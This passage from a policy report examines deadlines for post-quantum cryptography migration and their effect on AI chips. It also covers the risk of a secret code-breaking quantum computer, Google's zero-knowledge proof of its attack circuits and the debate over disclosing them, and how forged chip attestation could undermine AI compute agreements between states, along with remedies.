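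A civilian agency could buy the chip for a high-impact system, but the chip would need a firmware update by the end of 2030 to add ML-KEM to the link between CPU and GPU. The company could also move attestation to ML-DSA before the end of 2031, but it couldn't change the boot code. So the agency would have to retire the chip after four of its six years or persuade OMB that the boot check falls outside the rule.

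In a less sensitive federal system, the chip could run for its full life. NIST would deprecate the chip's algorithms for the last three years, but wouldn't disallow them until two years after the chip retired. The British and European timetables are similar. The chip would conflict with them only in the most important systems, in 2031 under the British timetable and 2030 under the European one. An Australian agency that followed its government's timetable would stop using the chip at the end of 2030.

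A private AI developer could still be running the chip in 2033 and beyond. If a CRQC appeared that year, an attacker could forge firmware for the chip even though its owner had missed no deadlines.

The same chip could meet all of these dates if it had an LMS or ML-DSA-87 boot check and updatable firmware. The company has to make that choice in 2026, before the first deadline for use and before anyone knows what the contractor rule will require.

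### Are agencies on schedule, and what will it cost?

US agencies were slow to prepare. GAO examined 24 of them and found that none had fully carried out three basic preparations, including listing vulnerable cryptography and estimating the funding needed to replace it. GAO blamed a shortage of cryptographic expertise, missing procedures and a lack of plans for testing. It made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, and 12 of those agencies agreed with their recommendations. The public version of the report came out in October 2026, but its findings date from a restricted September 2025 version, so they don't show how agencies have responded to the new order.

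The schedule is faster than previous changes of cryptography, which took 10 to 20 years according to NIST guidance summarised in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026). The order allows four and a half years for key exchange and five and a half for signatures. NIST writes that the deadlines "leave little margin" (quoted in Coker). Agencies had to submit plans that followed IR 8547 by 22 October, five days before NIST published the final version.

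The only official estimate of the total cost predates the new deadlines. In July 2024, the White House estimated that converting priority civilian systems between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion, or roughly $650 million a year. The estimate was rough and excluded national security systems. Doing the work sooner could raise the cost, because agencies would have to replace some equipment before it wore out.

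Early replacement would be especially expensive for AI hardware. At about $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion, over a third of the White House's estimate for the civilian government. Adding the cryptography at the design stage instead takes very little silicon, since Caliptra's lattice accelerator would occupy about 0.01% of an H100's area, although the manufacturer also has to pay for engineering, testing and certification.

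## What if a state secretly had a code-breaking quantum computer?

A state probably couldn't hide a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) for a decade, but it might hide one for a year or two. In that time it could forge the signed chip reports that other states use to check its AI computing. Even the suspicion that a state had a CRQC could ruin an agreement that relies on these reports, because a forged signature looks exactly like a genuine one.

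### Secrets that lasted decades

Polish and British codebreakers read messages from Germany's Enigma cipher machine before and during the Second World War. Thousands of people worked on the project, yet Britain kept it secret until the 1970s.

*The Coming CRQC Blackout* (Ivezic, 2026) gives two later examples. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ conceived of public-key cryptography around 1970, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks devised what is now called RSA. GCHQ kept this work classified until 1997, long after outsiders had reinvented it. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes in the input affect the output. IBM kept the method secret at the NSA's request, and academics rediscovered it only in the late 1980s.

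GCHQ and IBM hid ideas, so their success suggests that someone could hide a better quantum circuit, but it is weaker evidence that someone could hide the machine needed to run it. The breaking of Enigma is a closer parallel because the codebreakers used many machines, but they had wartime censorship and no commercial rivals.

### What would give the machine away?

Parker (2023), in *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption*, calls a secret CRQC extremely unlikely, for four reasons:

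- A secret project would have to outpace well-funded companies that advertise their progress to attract customers.
- Few people have the necessary skills, and their colleagues would notice if many of them stopped publishing.
- The machine might draw 125 megawatts, a large part of a typical coal plant's output.
- Some commercial uses need smaller machines than code-breaking does, so companies would probably announce those first.

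The last two reasons have weakened since 2023. Google's half-million-qubit design would draw about 3 megawatts if power scales with the number of qubits and the power estimate was for a machine with 20 million, the leading figure at the time. An ordinary data centre could easily supply that much power, which is what 4,500 H100s draw. Parker's example of a commercial use, modelling a catalyst, needed a fifth as many qubits as code-breaking, but the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 has since fallen about twentyfold. Estimates for chemistry have fallen too, so it is no longer clear whether commercial use or code-breaking will come first.

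Ivezic points out that outsiders can track orders for lasers and cooling equipment, but they can't track improvements such as a faster decoder or a better way to produce magic states. A publicly known machine could therefore gain the ability to break keys without any change that outsiders could see.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme to find every company on a plausible path to a useful quantum computer. DARPA reports that the programme has evaluated 20 companies and that its director thinks someone will probably build a "utility-scale" machine by 2033. The programme gives American officials a close look at these companies' work, but not at the work in a foreign state's laboratories. Ivezic cites a US congressional commission that assumes China deliberately obscures its most advanced quantum work.

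The most plausible secret is therefore that a known machine can do more than its owner admits. A head start of a year or two seems possible. Bernstein's 2023 forecast allowed three years between a secret break of RSA-2048 and a public one.

### Google's zero-knowledge proof

Researchers used to publish their quantum attacks in full. On 31 March 2026, Google published its estimate for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve but withheld the circuits. It consulted the US government first and urged other teams to do the same, according to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026).

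In place of the circuits, Google released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. It works like this:

1. Google published a program that tests circuits for adding two points on Bitcoin's curve, the operation that takes up most of the attack.
2. The program takes the secret circuit as input and computes its SHA-256 hash. Google published the hash, so it can't later substitute a different circuit.
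3. The program uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 random test inputs, which prevents Google from simply picking easy ones.
4. The program runs the circuit on every input, checks the answers and counts the qubits and Toffoli gates. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit is made of reversible logic that also works on ordinary bits.
5. A tool called SP1 converts the run into a short mathematical proof. Anyone can use it to confirm that a circuit with the published hash passed the tests, without seeing the circuit.

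One circuit passed with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. A full attack repeats the addition a few dozen times, which gives Google's published totals.

The circuits could pass the tests and still be wrong on some inputs. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have about one chance in 10³⁹ of passing all 9,024 tests, but one that failed on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 tries. A dishonest prover could keep making trivial changes to such a circuit until it passed. Errors this rare hardly matter here, because Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors in the additions. The proof also doesn't show whether anyone has a machine that could run the circuits.

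Anyone who checks Google's zero-knowledge proof has to trust the software used to verify it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how Google's original verifier accepted a forged proof for an impossible circuit with no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the bugs that allowed the forgery, and its scientific results were unaffected. But states that used similar proofs to verify a treaty would need to examine the code as carefully as the mathematics.

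### Should researchers withhold their attacks?

Babbush and colleagues argue that detailed circuits could help attackers, while defenders need only the resource estimates to plan their migration. Security researchers normally withhold details of a flaw until the affected system's owner has had time to fix it, and elliptic-curve cryptography will take years to replace.

Aaronson gave a similar warning in December 2025. He expected researchers to stop publishing estimates for quantum attacks at some point, and added that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already". He compared this secrecy to that of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who estimated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and told only the military.

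The cryptographer Nadia Heninger then argued that her field had debated this for decades and settled on publishing, often after a 90-day wait. Her argument moved Aaronson towards openness, as he explains in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*. After Google's announcement, he wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he doubted secrecy would help for long, since other groups now knew that a smaller circuit existed.

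He was proved right two months later, when Schrottenloher published circuits of similar size. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that Google's earlier papers had given away the main ideas. Gidney, who designed the original circuits, now says "We should just publish openly." He argues that announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find, and that a proof shows violent attackers whom to threaten for the details.

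*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to improve the point-addition circuit. By 26 July, the best entry's qubit count multiplied by its gate count was less than half of Google's figure. Its task was easier because one of the two points was ordinary data, but a version adapted for the real attack used 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, fewer of both than either Google circuit. Long and colleagues caution that the counting rules differ.

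The case for publishing the circuits is stronger than the case for withholding them, because they are useless without a code-breaking quantum computer, and a state able to build one could probably design its own circuits.

Ivezic expects institutions to draw the opposite conclusion, that partial disclosure fails, and to publish nothing. Published results would then show only the minimum that the leading laboratories can do. He has heard rumours that companies are already holding back results, but says he can't verify them.

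### A cheater forges its reports

Suppose two rival states agree to limit AI training and check each other through signed reports from their chips. Ansari argues that such agreements need tamper-evident hardware, like that used in nuclear inspections, so that cheating leaves traces even if it remains possible. A state that forged signatures with a secret code-breaking quantum computer would leave no such traces.

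No published study appears to cover this situation, so the cases and remedies below are inferences from how chip reports work, except where a source is cited.

Suppose a state has declared 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If the chips' attestation reports rely on P-384 certificates, a fast quantum computer could find the manufacturer's root key in about an hour and a half, and the state could then use that key to forge every report.

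Physical evidence might still expose false reports about what the chips were doing. At full power, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts, so a power meter would reveal the deception if the state reported them as idle. But if the state reported permitted work, such as running chatbots, the power use could look normal. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

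### An honest state is not believed

Now suppose the state is honest about having no code-breaking quantum computer, but its rival suspects it has one. The state can show inspectors every quantum computer it admits to owning, but it can't prove that there are no others.

The table shows how much suspicion remains after a clean report if the rival initially thought there was a 10% chance of cheating and genuine reports would expose a cheater 95% of the time.

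| Believed chance that a cheater could forge reports | Remaining suspicion of cheating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

Believing there is a 20% chance that the reports are forged leaves more than four times as much suspicion as before, even if no quantum computer exists. If forgery is considered certain, the reports are worthless. A state whose own signed reports show a violation could also claim that its accuser had forged them.

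In ordinary networks, suspicion that a state has a CRQC can help by prompting organisations to migrate to post-quantum cryptography. Parker expects most vulnerable organisations to do so as soon as a CRQC seems plausible, and *Surviving the Quantum Cryptocalypse* (Lindsay, 2020) calls the quantum threat a self-denying prophecy because credible warnings prompt countermeasures. But treaty partners can't respond this way if their chips' boot code accepts only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures.

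### Why a holder might wait

A state with a secret code-breaking quantum computer might prefer to use it to read its rivals' military and diplomatic messages rather than to forge attestation reports. Any forged report that conflicted with power meter readings or an inspection could reveal the machine and push those rivals to change their encryption. Allied commanders faced the same problem with Enigma, so they often sent a reconnaissance plane to "discover" a convoy that decrypted messages had already located.

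Forgery would make more sense if the forbidden AI system were worth more than the intelligence, or if physical checks were too weak to contradict the reports. Otherwise, the agreement is probably more likely to fail because of mistrust than forgery. This shouldn't reassure a rival much, since a state that had a CRQC and was waiting would behave just like a state without one.

### Which remedies would work?

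Hash-based signatures, which don't rely on lattices, would do the most to restore trust, as long as the boot check uses them too. SLH-DSA, one such scheme, is slow to sign, but that hardly matters for a weekly report. Requiring verifiers to check a second signature from an unrelated post-quantum algorithm, such as ML-DSA, would guard against a secret break or a software flaw in one of the two.

The two states could also each install a signing key, so that every report needed both signatures. This would protect against a manufacturer that secretly helps its own government. But if both keys used P-384, a fast quantum computer would need only three hours to break both, instead of an hour and a half to break one.

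Inspections provide evidence that doesn't depend on signatures. If a cheater had altered the firmware on 5% of its chips, inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have only a 0.6% chance of missing all the altered ones. They would have to read the firmware with their own equipment and arrive before the host could restore the genuine version. Infrared imaging can help find undeclared data centres, as Ansari notes, but it doesn't show what their chips are computing.

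### Challenge keys as an alarm

States could also publish challenge keys that nobody should be able to break. Schneier (2023), in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer*, recalls that cryptographers created the RSA Factoring Challenge to make people prove claimed breakthroughs. For elliptic curves, the organisers could derive each public key from the hash of a published sentence, so that even they wouldn't know the private key. A series of keys of increasing length would give earlier warning than a single full-size key.

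Old Bitcoin wallets already serve a similar purpose. Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins protected by an early type of script that exposes the public key. A criminal with a CRQC would be tempted to take them, but an intelligence agency would probably leave both the coins and the challenge keys alone. Unbroken keys are therefore only weak evidence that no state is hiding a CRQC, though a broken key would be strong evidence that someone has one.

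An agreement could specify what happens if a challenge key is broken. For example, signed reports might stop counting as evidence until inspectors had visited the declared sites and replaced the vulnerable keys. A worried state could then demand inspections under the agreement instead of abandoning it.
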